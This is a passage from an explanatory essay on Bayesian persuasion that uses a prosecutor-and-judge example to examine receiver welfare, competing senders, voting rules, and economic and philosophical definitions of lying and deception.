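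If the sender decides when to stop testing based only on results the receiver has also seen, his decision gives her no further information about the state, so she doesn't need to correct her posterior for it. Fowlie contrasts this with significance testing, where a researcher who keeps collecting data can eventually get as small a p-value as he wants, even against a true hypothesis. A sender who tries this on a Bayesian receiver may have to keep testing forever.

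Ville's inequality limits the errors on one question, however many messages bear on it, but not the total over many questions. Suppose someone is innocent of 20 unrelated accusations, and the judge has a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.9 for each. The prosecutor's best scheme gives each accusation a 1 in 21 chance of a wrongful conviction. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful conviction is about 62 percent.

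## Is the receiver worse off for being persuaded?

The judge is as well off as she would be with no information. Without an investigation, she acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. Under the prosecutor's best scheme, she is right about all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70 in total. The scheme replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. She regards the two errors as equally bad, so her expected utility stays at 0.7.

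| | Correct verdicts | Wrongful acquittals | Wrongful convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Prosecutor's best scheme | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Full disclosure | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with full disclosure, she loses 30 correct verdicts. Whether persuasion has harmed her therefore depends on what she would otherwise have known.

### Why her gain is exactly zero

Evidence benefits a decision-maker only if it leads her to an action she strictly prefers to the one she would have taken without it. The judge acquits after the report "i", as she would have done with no report. After "g", she convicts, but she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Her expected utility is therefore the same as if she ignored every report and acquitted everyone.

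This remains true if she weighs the errors differently. Let a wrongful conviction cost her t and a wrongful acquittal 1 − t, which makes t her action threshold, and let the prior p be below t. With no information, she acquits everyone, at an expected cost of p(1 − t). Under the prosecutor's best scheme, she convicts a share p/t of defendants, of whom a share 1 − t are innocent, so her expected cost is

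t × (p/t) × (1 − t) = p(1 − t).

In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.9, persuasion replaces 630 wrongful acquittals with 70 wrongful convictions. The receiver considers each wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the two outcomes are equally bad to her.

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) proves the same result for any finite number of states when one person decides whether to approve a proposal. The sender recommends approval in every state where she should approve, then adds states where she should reject, starting with those where approval harms her least, until her average gain from approving is zero. The same applies to a customer who tries a product before buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that the trial that is best for the firm leaves the customer no surplus.

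The judge would do better if she could commit to a stricter standard than her own preferences imply. If she convicted only at a posterior of 0.75 or above, the prosecutor would have to produce stronger evidence. He would get 40 convictions, 10 of them wrongful, and she would be right in 90 cases out of 100. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) makes this point about receivers who otherwise gain nothing from persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the extreme case, in which both parties can commit and one action is always worst for the sender. The receiver can then threaten to take that action whenever she is less than certain, which forces the sender to disclose everything. If the judge cannot commit, the threat is not credible, because she would rather convict at a posterior of 0.6 and the prosecutor knows it. A binding standard of proof set by someone else would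 solve this problem.

### The value of free information

The judge's gain can't fall below zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a single Bayesian decision-maker. The proof compares choosing an action after each realization s with choosing one action in advance:

Σ P(s) maxₐ E[u(a, ω) | s] ≥ maxₐ Σ P(s) E[u(a, ω) | s] = maxₐ E[u(a, ω)].

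On the left, she picks the best action a for each realization. In the middle, she must use the same action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could still choose the same action every time. The last step averages over the realizations to give the expected utility she would get without information. The inequality is strict if some possible realization makes her original choice strictly worse than another action, which neither of the judge's realizations does.

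In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The information must cost nothing. Obtaining it must not change the state, the available actions or their payoffs, so nobody else may behave differently because the receiver is informed. She must update by Bayes' theorem with the right likelihoods and then maximize expected utility. The judge meets these conditions when the alternative is no investigation.

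The theorem also measures expected utility by the judge's own prior. The prosecutor's scheme makes her only just willing to convict, so she can end up worse off if that prior is wrong. Suppose she and the prosecutor both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the true figure is 20 percent. Without information, she would acquit everyone and be right in 80 cases out of 100. Under the scheme, she convicts 20 guilty people and acquits about 46 innocent ones, so she is right in only 66. If the true figure were 40 percent, the scheme would raise her correct verdicts from 60 to about 74.

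Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason. But not every departure from Bayes' theorem exposes a receiver to harm. A receiver who reacts too little to evidence ends up with a belief partway between the prior and the correct posterior. If she switches to a new action, it is at least as good as her old one at this mistaken belief, though it was no better at the prior. The difference in expected utility between two actions is linear in belief, so the new action is also at least as good at the correct posterior, which lies further along the same line. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion does not hurt the biased receiver in its model. Its examples show that she may be better or worse off if the sender knows about her bias. By contrast, a judge who took every "g" as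 proof of guilt, whatever the scheme, would be easy to exploit. The prosecutor would produce "g" for everyone, and the judge would be right only 30 times in 100.

### Single cases and other people

Although the judge's expected gain is zero, the scheme changes 60 of her verdicts, correcting 30 and making 30 wrong. When she convicts an innocent person after "g", she makes a mistake she would have avoided with no investigation. Good's theorem allows this because it concerns only her average payoff over all cases.

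It does not protect the defendants either. Without an investigation, every innocent defendant goes free, but under the prosecutor's scheme three in seven are convicted. The judge is indifferent between the two outcomes only because she counts a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal as equally bad. A citizen who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad would rate the harm from errors per 100 defendants at 30 without an investigation and 270 with one.

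In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2021) give a general method for studying people whose welfare depends on what an observer believes about them. They define the Bayes welfare set as all the combinations of expected welfare, one figure for each type of person, that a signaling scheme can produce.

A defendant's welfare here is the probability of acquittal, written as a pair with the innocent first and the guilty second. No information gives (1, 1), full disclosure gives (1, 0), and the prosecutor's scheme gives (4/7, 0). The Bayes welfare set is the triangle with these three corners. The judge convicts only groups in which at least half are guilty, so the share of innocent defendants she convicts cannot exceed 3/7 of the share of guilty defendants she convicts. No scheme makes either type better off than no information, because everyone is then acquitted, although full disclosure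 is equally good for the innocent.

Such sets are hard to find because each type has its own distribution of posteriors. Doval and Smolin solve this by multiplying a type's welfare at each belief by the posterior probability of that type divided by its prior, and then averaging over everyone. For the innocent, the adjusted welfare is (1 − μ)/0.7 when the judge's probability of guilt μ is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The lowest expected welfare that any scheme can give them is the value, at the prior, of the largest convex function that never exceeds this graph. Between 0 and 0.5, that function is the line from (0, 10/7) to (0.5, 0), so its value at the prior of 0.3 is 4/7. The construction is the same as the prosecutor's concave closure, except that it bounds the graph from below instead of above.

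Doval and Smolin also show how to find the efficient schemes, meaning those for which no alternative makes every type better off. Each one solves an ordinary persuasion problem in which a planner maximizes a weighted sum of the types' welfare. Some scheme makes every type strictly better off than no information does if and only if, for every choice of weights, the planner would gain from disclosing some information.

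Their example of an online marketplace meets this condition. Shoppers value a product at 1, 2 or 3. The probabilities of these values are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 for high-type shoppers and 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for low-type shoppers, who make up 60 percent of the total. A seller who can't tell the types apart charges 2, which gives high types an expected surplus of 0.6 and low types 0.2. If the marketplace identifies half of the high types to the seller and mixes the rest with the low types, the seller charges the identified shoppers 3, which leaves them no surplus, and charges everyone else 1. Prices of 1 and 2 are equally profitable in the mixed group, and the example assumes that the seller picks the lower. High types now have an expected surplus of 0.7 and low types 0.6. Both types gain on average, but the high-type shoppers whom the marketplace identifies lose.

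Sometimes information can only redistribute welfare. If a lender approves loans with a probability proportional to the applicant's expected chance of repaying, every disclosure scheme produces the same overall approval rate. The scheme that most raises one type's approval rate separates that type from all worse types and pairs it with better ones, one at a time. Pairing it with worse types lowers its rate the most.

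### When the receiver gains

Sharing interests with the sender can help a receiver, but the benefit does not always grow gradually as their interests align. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, the politician gets the whole benefit of full information if the lobbying group's weight on the socially best policy is above one half, and none of it if the weight is below one half. It makes no difference how extreme the group's own favorite policy is, because the resulting loss to the group is the same on average whatever study it commissions.

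The prosecutor's problem has a similar jump. Suppose he gains less from convicting an innocent person than from convicting a guilty one. As long as he still gains something from convicting the innocent, his best scheme stays the same and the judge gains nothing. He discloses everything only when he would rather see the innocent acquitted. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that closer agreement can even reduce the information the judge receives, because a sender whose interests are closer to hers may need less evidence to sway her.

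The judge can also gain from persuasion if she has a further option, even if she never uses it. Suppose she can adjourn a case, which is worth 0.6 to her whether or not the defendant is guilty and nothing to the prosecutor. At the prior of 0.3 she still acquits, which gives her an expected utility of 0.7. But she now convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.6, because below that adjourning is better than convicting. Under the prosecutor's best scheme, she assigns guilt a probability of 0 in half of all cases and 0.6 in the other half. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, a gain of 0.1. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and adjourning, but strictly prefers both to acquitting.

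Uncertainty about the judge's threshold can have the same effect. Suppose the prosecutor thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.75. Evidence that raises her belief in guilt to 0.5 appears in 60 percent of cases but persuades only a lenient judge, so he expects a conviction rate of 30 percent. Evidence that raises it to 0.75 appears in 40 percent of cases and persuades either judge. He therefore chooses the stronger evidence, and a lenient judge is then right in 90 cases out of 100. A strict judge still gains nothing. If the prosecutor thought the chance of a strict judge was below one third, he would aim for 0.5, and a lenient judge would gain nothing either.

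The ability to check the evidence is a less reliable safeguard. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little more information after "g" would benefit the judge, since she is exactly at her threshold. But a sender who expects her to investigate can change what he discloses. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) studies a sender who finds disclosure costly and can let the receiver's own favorable discoveries replace some of it. It finds that, with two states and two actions, cheaper verification can leave receivers at every threshold less informed in the end, and worse off. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the sender's behavior changes when verification becomes cheaper.

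### Competing senders

The judge does best when a defense attorney with exactly opposite interests can also commission investigations. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium. Either lawyer can add evidence, but neither can remove what the other has produced. Suppose some evidence leaves the judge at 0.5, so that she convicts. The defense can add a test that proves guilt in about 2 percent of those cases and lowers the probability of guilt to 0.49 in the rest, where she now acquits. The prosecutor then gains from adding a test that moves her from 0.49 to either 0 or 0.5. Whenever the judge is less than certain, one of the lawyers wants to add evidence. Working alone, the defense attorney would have commissioned no investigation, and the prosecutor would have chosen his usual scheme.

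Senders who share an interest in secrecy may not reveal everything. In a variant, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the court must establish whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or through torture. Both lawyers also want to keep terrorist organizations from learning the answer. If they care moderately about this, their evidence in equilibrium keeps the court's belief out of a range around one half but may not settle the question. If they care enough, neither reveals anything.

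Competition can also leave the receiver worse off. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a receiver needs to know two facts, one of which matters 100 times as much to her as the other. Two senders with identical interests would like to reveal only the important one. But if each expects the other to reveal the unimportant one, neither can gain by adding the important one, so the receiver may learn only the unimportant one. Her expected utility is then 0.51, compared with about 1.01 if only the important fact is revealed. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition has an ambiguous effect on how much senders reveal. They identify the condition on the available evidence under which competition never produces less information than collusion, whatever the senders' preferences. The model with the two lawyers meets this condition,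 because each sender can always turn the existing evidence into any more informative evidence. The receiver can still lose from competition when the condition holds, because two bodies of evidence may differ without either being more informative, as in the example of the two facts.

In other models, senders compete to be chosen by the receiver. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar senders reveal more about their proposals as the number of senders grows, and in the limit they reveal everything. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), the receiver chooses one sender after all of them have committed to their schemes. If the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, she gets the entire benefit of the information in every equilibrium.

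Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, extend the idea to conversations with several AI systems. Their result requires a weighted combination of the systems' goals to come close to the user's, but no single system has to share her goals. For example, a doctor might consult systems that each favor one company's drugs but otherwise want the best treatment. If every relevant company has a system, their biases cancel out on average. If a perfectly aligned system could have taught the doctor which treatment is best, she then does about as well in every equilibrium as she would have with that system. The result depends on every relevant bias being offset. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) considers senders who each observe the truth imperfectly, and gives conditions under which the receiver still achieves her optimal utility.

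### How a group can lose

When several people decide by vote, free information can leave all of them worse off. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, A, B and C, and three equally likely states. A politician wants them to approve a proposal by simple majority. Rejecting it gives everyone 0, and approving it gives the following payoffs.

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
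| Voter A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Voter B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| Voter C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

Without information, each voter expects to lose 0.3 if the proposal passes, so all three vote against it. If they knew the state, two of them would still vote against it. The politician commissions a study that rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. If it rules out c, voters A and B each think their own best state has probability one half. Each then expects to gain 0.05 if the proposal passes, so they vote for it and outvote C. Whichever state the study rules out, two voters expect to gain, so the proposal always passes.

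Each voter is in the winning majority two thirds of the time, with an expected gain of 0.05, and loses 1 for certain the rest of the time, for an average of −0.3. This happens even though all of them update correctly and vote for what they then expect to be best. Good's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the person who receives the information makes the decision. Voter A controls only one vote, and the study also changes how B and C vote.

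A unanimity rule would prevent this loss. The three payoffs from approval add up to −0.9 in every state, so at any belief at least one voter expects to lose and would block the proposal. Alonso and Câmara prove that under unanimity the politician's optimal study never makes any voter worse off on average. If approval takes only k votes out of a larger number, at most k − 1 voters can strictly gain, because if k voters did, the politician could make the study slightly less informative and win approval more often. So under a simple majority rule, a majority of voters never gain, and they may lose. This can happen even if all the voters would agree once they knew the state, because they may still disagree when they have only partial evidence.

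Stricter voting rules can block proposals that most voters would benefit from, but they also force the politician to provide better evidence. If the voters rank the states in the same order and would agree under full information, every one of them weakly prefers unanimity to any other rule. They might prefer even more to promise to approve only proposals backed by a fully informative study, but a majority would break that promise when a very good but imperfect study favored approval. A voting rule is easier to enforce than such a promise. Alonso and Câmara suggest that if prosecutors are more eager than jurors to convict, requiring more jurors to agree would lead prosecutors to produce more informative evidence.

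## Is a misleading realization a lie or a deception?

When an innocent defendant produces "g", the judge's probability of innocence falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and she convicts. Economists and philosophers have proposed several definitions of lying and deception, and whether this case counts as either depends on the definition. The definitions differ mostly in what they compare the judge's belief with: her prior, the belief another message would have given her, the belief that the prosecutor's rule entitles her to, or the truth.

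### Is "g" a lie?

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie by the accepted meaning of a message. A message has an accepted meaning if both parties understand it to say that the true state belongs to a certain set. The message is a lie if the true state is outside that set, and true otherwise. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. These definitions don't depend on the speaker's motives or the listener's reaction.

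"He is guilty" is therefore a lie when said of an innocent defendant, while "He is guilty or innocent" is true but uninformative. A bare "g" on a laboratory report is neither true nor a lie, because it has no accepted meaning. Sobel reaches the same conclusion about a model of military feints, in which an attacker moves resources between two fronts and the defender sees only a noisy signal of the move. The attacker misleads the defender but does not lie, because the signals have no accepted meaning in the model.

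If the prosecutor had the laboratory print "He is guilty" wherever it now prints "g", he would tell 30 lies per 100 defendants. But a judge who knew the scheme would still put the probability of guilt at 0.5 after reading those words, and her verdicts would be the same. Whether the prosecutor lies therefore depends only on his wording. Sobel proves a similar result for cheap talk: any informative equilibrium of the standard model can be relabeled so that the sender lies and the receiver acts as before. Everyday examples are inflated sales claims and letters of recommendation, which readers discount.

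The calibrated message, "guilty with probability one half", fits the evidence best. Sobel is unsure whether a statement of probability can be a lie. He would like to say that a weather forecaster lies if she knows the chance of rain is 95 percent and reports 5 percent, but an observer could hardly prove it from one day's weather. He solves this formally by treating the probabilities themselves as the states, so that a forecast has an accepted meaning that can be true or false.

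In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) model a sender whose messages each assert a probability distribution over the states, and they name the prosecutor and judge as one application. The sender's strategy is calibrated if, among the cases in which he sends a given message, the states occur with the asserted probabilities. Guo and Shmaya give the example of the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 of these homes in and around Chicago and found that only 53.1 percent had an accepted offer in that time, so the label was miscalibrated.

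The prosecutor passes this test. He sends "guilty with probability one half" about 60 defendants in 100, and 30 of those 60 are guilty. If he sent "guilty with probability 0.9" about the same people, he would overstate the probability of guilt by 0.4 in 60 percent of cases, an average miscalibration of 0.24.

Calibration is a property of the prosecutor's strategy, so it doesn't determine what he is telling the judge about one person. The message "guilty with probability one half" can be read as a report of his own confidence or of how often such messages concern guilty people. If he knows only that the investigation came out "g", the message is true on both readings. If he privately knows that the defendant is innocent, it is false as a report of his confidence but still true as a report of frequency. The sender in Guo and Shmaya's main model knows the state, and his strategy can still be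 calibrated.

Most philosophers think that whether a statement is a lie depends partly on what the speaker believes and intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional view is that a person lies by making a statement she believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. On this view, a prosecutor who gives the calibrated message and believes it does not lie. A prosecutor who says "He is guilty" based only on "g", while thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, does not lie either, because he doesn't believe the statement is false. Sobel would be inclined to call this second statement a lie whenever the defendant turns out to be innocent, though he allows that one could judge such statements by what the speaker had observed.

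People seem to judge whether a statement is a lie mainly by whether the speaker believed it was false. Sobel cites a study in which the linguists Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight stories. The stories differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors mattered, but the four stories people most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

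A truthful statement can deceive someone. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that he has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. Some would apply the word "lie" to any statement meant to deceive, so for them, whether the calibrated message is a lie depends on whether it is deceptive.

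### Comparing "g" with another message

For Sobel, deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Let μ(· | m) be her posterior after message m, and let θ be the true state. The message m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n, after which she still thinks θ possible, such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all. Her belief after m is then the belief she would have had after n, mixed with pure error.

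A message is strongly deceptive if some other message n would have given her a different belief that satisfies

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ),

where I(· | θ) is certainty of the true state and p has the same range. This means that her belief after n lies on the straight line between her belief after m and the truth. Finally, a message is damaging in state θ if another message would have led her to an action that is better for her in that state.

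The realization "g" meets all three definitions when the defendant is innocent. The judge's beliefs, written as (probability of innocence, probability of guilt), are (0.5, 0.5) after "g" and (1, 0) after "i".

- **Deceptive.** (0.5, 0.5) = ½ × (1, 0) + ½ × (0, 1), where (0, 1) is certainty of guilt.
- **Strongly deceptive.** (1, 0) = 0 × (0.5, 0.5) + 1 × (1, 0), so the condition holds with p = 0.
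- **Damaging.** She convicts after "g", which is worth 0 to her when the defendant is innocent. After "i" she would have acquitted, which is worth 1.

With only two states, the definitions of deceptive and strongly deceptive coincide. A message is deceptive whenever another one would have given the truth a higher probability. If the defendant is guilty, "g" is not deceptive, because the only other message would have convinced the judge that he was innocent.

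One of Sobel's examples has the same structure as the prosecutor's scheme, with state 1 as guilt and message B as "g". The sender always sends B in state 1, and in state 0 he sometimes sends A and sometimes B. The receiver is therefore certain of the state after A but uncertain after B. Sobel classes B as strongly deceptive in state 0.

Sobel proves that a strongly deceptive message is damaging, whatever the receiver's preferences, as long as no action is optimal for her after both messages. At exactly 0.5, the judge is indifferent, so acquitting is still optimal and the theorem doesn't apply. In this case, "g" is damaging only because she breaks the tie in the prosecutor's favor. If he lowers the 3/7 slightly, she strictly prefers to convict after "g", and the theorem applies.

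In Sobel's account, a receiver can be deceived without making a mistake. He writes that in cheap talk a rational receiver is not deceived "on average", but that in some states the sender still leads her to an inferior decision. She knows this will happen and can prevent it only by ignoring all the messages. Sobel adds that she prefers to listen, because informative messages are worth having even if some harm her.

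A scheme can deceive the receiver in particular cases and still leave her better off overall. This judge loses nothing by ignoring the investigation, but the lenient judge from the earlier example gains from persuasion because the prosecutor does not know how strict she is. In that example, the investigation still produces incriminating evidence against 10 of the 70 innocent defendants, and each time the evidence is deceptive and damaging by Sobel's definitions.

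American consumer law comes close to Sobel's notion of damage. In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) reports that the Federal Trade Commission calls a practice deceptive if it misleads consumers who are acting reasonably and materially affects them. His example is Kellogg's advertisements for Frosted Mini-Wheats, which referred to a study and stated that children who ate the cereal were 20 percent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. According to the Commission, the claim was not literally false but was misleading, since half the children showed no improvement. Unlike the judge, the shoppers had not been told how the evidence was produced.

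### Comparing "g" with the prior

Another tradition, which began with the study of animal signals, compares the receiver's new belief with her old one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms formalized it in his 2010 book *Signals*. According to Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense by comparing each party's payoff with what it would have been had the receiver known the true state.

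By this standard, too, "g" deceives the judge about an innocent defendant. It lowers the judge's probability of innocence from 0.7 to 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 and the judge gets 0, whereas if the judge knew the truth, the prosecutor would get 0 and the judge 1. This happens systematically, to three in seven innocent defendants.

Fallis and Lewis agree with the general idea but reject Skyrms's details. They call a signal misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but with two states, lowering the probability of the true state makes a belief less accurate on every proposed measure. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so a perfect score is 0. When the defendant is innocent, "g" raises the judge's score from 0.18 to 0.5.

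They also want the sender's benefit to explain why he sends the misleading signal. In one of their examples, a signal passes Skyrms's test even though the sender's strategy earns him 8.3 on average and saying nothing informative would earn him 12, so the misleading signal may be an accident. The prosecutor's "g" is not an accident, because his scheme wins him more convictions than either full disclosure or silence would.

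In a footnote to their paper, Fallis and Lewis discuss an example from other philosophers that closely resembles the judge's case. A signal moves the receiver's probabilities for two states from (1/4, 3/4) to (1/2, 1/2) when the second state is true, much as the judge moves from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.5, 0.5). Fallis and Lewis accept the example as deception. They also think a receiver can be deceived even when she knows what the sender is doing, as a poker player can be by an opponent she knows to be bluffing.

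Sobel considers using the prior as the baseline but objects that a message could then count as deceptive even if the receiver would have believed the same thing whatever the sender did, and that the sender may have no way to avoid deceiving her. Neither problem can arise for the judge. If her belief doesn't depend on the message, it stays at the prior by Bayes' theorem, so she hasn't been misled. And because her posteriors average to the prior, any scheme has at least one message after which she assigns the true state a probability no lower than her prior. Sobel notes that the second objection requires a receiver whose beliefs are out of equilibrium.

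With two states and a receiver who updates correctly, a message that lowers the probability of the true state below its prior is also deceptive in Sobel's sense, because some other message must give that state at least its prior probability. The converse fails because a message can raise the probability of the true state above its prior and still leave it lower than another message would.

Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, raises a different problem for theories like Skyrms's. He analyzes sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel, and finds cases of full cooperation that these theories would class as deceptive. Medical screening illustrates part of the difficulty. A doctor and a healthy patient may both want a test, knowing that it gives some false positives. A false positive lowers the patient's probability of being healthy, just as "g" lowers the judge's probability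 of innocence. That alone can't make the doctor a deceiver, so a definition based on the prior depends heavily on how it treats the sender's interests.

### Comparing "g" with what the rule warrants

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, measure deception against the sender's own rule. They treat any lottery the sender uses as part of the state, so the rule prescribes exactly one message in each state. He deceives the receiver if he sends a different message and it gives her a different belief from the one she should have had under the rule. The size of the deception is the distance between these two beliefs.

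When the lottery assigns "g" to an innocent defendant, the rule prescribes "g". The judge's belief ends at 0.5, which is where the rule should leave it, so the distance between her actual and prescribed beliefs is zero and there is no deception. Eilat and Neeman use a very similar example, with a prior of one third and a threshold of one half. Their committed sender sends the favorable message half the time in the unfavorable state, and they do not count this as deceptive.

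Now suppose the prosecutor knows that this defendant is innocent and, out of conscience, reports "i" although the investigation came out "g". The judge becomes certain of innocence, which is correct, and acquits. For Eilat and Neeman, he has deceived her, because her probability of guilt is 0 when it should have been 0.5. For Sobel, "i" is the only report that does not deceive her. If the prosecutor instead obeys the rule and reports "g", he deceives her by Sobel's account but not by Eilat and Neeman's.

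The false "i" is arguably a deception. The judge relies on the rule, and a prosecutor who regularly reported "i" falsely to save innocent defendants would mislead her in other cases. If he reported "i" for every innocent defendant, "g" would prove guilt, but she would still think it meant a one-half probability of guilt. In this case, however, his false report corrects her belief. He misrepresented the outcome of the investigation, but it would be odd to say that he deceived her about whether the defendant was guilty.

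Eilat and Neeman defend their standard by arguing that deception must be relative to what the receiver expects, since a sender can't deceive her if she doesn't believe him. This is a good reason to look at the beliefs she actually forms, but Sobel does that too. In his account, a message that doesn't influence her beliefs is never deceptive. The argument doesn't settle whether to compare those beliefs with the rule or with the truth.

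By Eilat and Neeman's definition, a sender who follows his rule can't deceive a receiver who knows it. The definition suits their study of how a cost of deception limits what a sender can credibly say, but it settles the question about "g" regardless of the details of the case.

### Is a posterior of one half a false belief?

Fallis and Lewis summarize the traditional philosophical definition of deception as giving a person a false belief on purpose. This definition assumes that a belief is either true or false, so it is not obvious how to apply it to a judge who is exactly undecided.

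One could call her belief false because it gives innocence a probability below 1. Sobel takes this to be roughly what philosophers mean by a false belief, but he finds it too broad for strategic settings, where fully accurate beliefs may be out of reach. This definition would also make her prior of 0.7 false, so "g" would only have replaced one false belief with another. One could instead call her belief false only if it gives the truth zero probability. But a Bayesian who knows the scheme never holds such a belief, so under this definition she could never be deceived.

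On a more natural approach, a person believes something outright if she gives it a high enough probability. At 0.5 the judge believes neither that the defendant is guilty nor that he is innocent. If 0.6 is enough for belief, she believed in his innocence before the investigation and has now lost a true belief without gaining a false one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still dispute whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can consist in preventing true ones. Those who insist on false belief usually say that someone who withholds the truth merely keeps another person in the dark. That description doesn't quite fit the judge either, since she gave the defendant's actual innocence a higher probability before the prosecutor informed her.

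Alternatively, she may believe the probability statement itself, that half of the defendants who produce "g" are guilty, in which case she is right.

Fallis and Lewis conclude that the traditional definition of deception is too narrow. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make him fold. They count this as deception, and "g" works in much the same way. The judge will convict if she has enough doubt about the defendant's innocence, even if she doesn't believe he is guilty.

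The problem shrinks as her action threshold rises. If she convicts only at 0.99, "g" leaves her nearly certain that an innocent person is guilty, which is a false belief in any ordinary sense. But the prosecutor can then mislead her about only one innocent defendant in 231. At a threshold of 0.5, he can mislead her about three in seven, but it is doubtful whether any of these cases involves a false belief.

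The definition also requires intention. The prosecutor wants convictions and chose a test that incriminates innocent people, but he may not know that this defendant is innocent. Whether he can form the necessary intention when he chooses the test is a separate question.

### Cases that divide the accounts

"g" is deceptive on every account that measures it against the prior or another message, so we can't use this case to tell which of those accounts is right. Suppose the prosecutor instead uses a scheme with three messages, which leave the probability of guilt at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and occur in 25, 25 and 50 percent of cases respectively. The average probability is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3, which equals the prior, so the scheme is feasible. It gets him fewer convictions than his best scheme.

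| | Low message | Middle message | High message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Innocent | 25 | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| Judge's posterior for guilt | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Verdict | acquit | acquit | convict | |

For each of the 20 innocent defendants who produce the middle message, the judge's probability of innocence rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the message has informed her relative to the prior. But the low message would have raised it to 1. By Sobel's definition, the middle message is therefore strongly deceptive. It isn't damaging, because the judge acquits after either message.

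Sobel accepts this consequence, observing that partial disclosure improves on the prior but is still deceptive, in his sense, when full disclosure is possible. The word "deceptive" is somewhat apt for a sender who knows that the defendant is innocent and chooses the weaker of two favorable messages. It is much less apt for a calibrated weather forecaster who says "20 percent" on a day when it later rains. The same comparison would make her forecast deceptive whenever she gives a higher figure on other days, even if she passed on everything she knew.

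The accounts split differently over the five guilty defendants with the middle message. The judge's probability of guilt falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and she wrongly acquits. The message is misleading relative to the prior. Sobel, who does not require the sender to benefit, counts it as both deceptive and damaging, because the high message would have led to a conviction. Skyrms, and Fallis and Lewis, would not call it deception, because they require the sender to benefit and the prosecutor has lost the case.

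With more than two states, even accounts that share a baseline can conflict. In the earlier alibi example, the three states are guilty, innocent without an alibi, and innocent with one. When the defendant is innocent without an alibi, the judge's probabilities for these states go from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and she convicts.

Skyrms would call "no alibi" misleading because it raises the probability of guilt, a false state. Fallis and Lewis would not, and they compare such cases to a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability that the ball is under each of the other two, one of which is also empty, but the player has plainly learned something. They add that Skyrms's test can class each of two successive pieces of evidence as misleading even when the two together raise the probability of the truth and lower that of every falsehood.

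Unlike a player in a shell game, the judge needs to know only whether the defendant is guilty, and her belief about that has become less accurate. Fallis and Lewis's conclusion therefore depends on how finely we divide the states. If the only states are guilty and innocent, the same evidence about the same person is misleading.

Fallis and Lewis find the same difficulty in nature. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males who respond. Once the males' responses have adapted to the mimicry, the signal indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby. It rules out the possibility that neither is there, but leaves the relative probability of a mate and a predator unchanged. Fallis and Lewis concluded that the signal is sneaky but not deceptive. They later changed their minds in *Animal deception and the content of signals*,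 which offers a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

Sobel's original definition also does not count "no alibi" as deceptive. It excludes the only other message, "alibi", from the comparison because the judge, on hearing it, would give no probability to the true state, in which the defendant is innocent and has no alibi. But "no alibi" is damaging, since a false report of an alibi would have led her to acquit.

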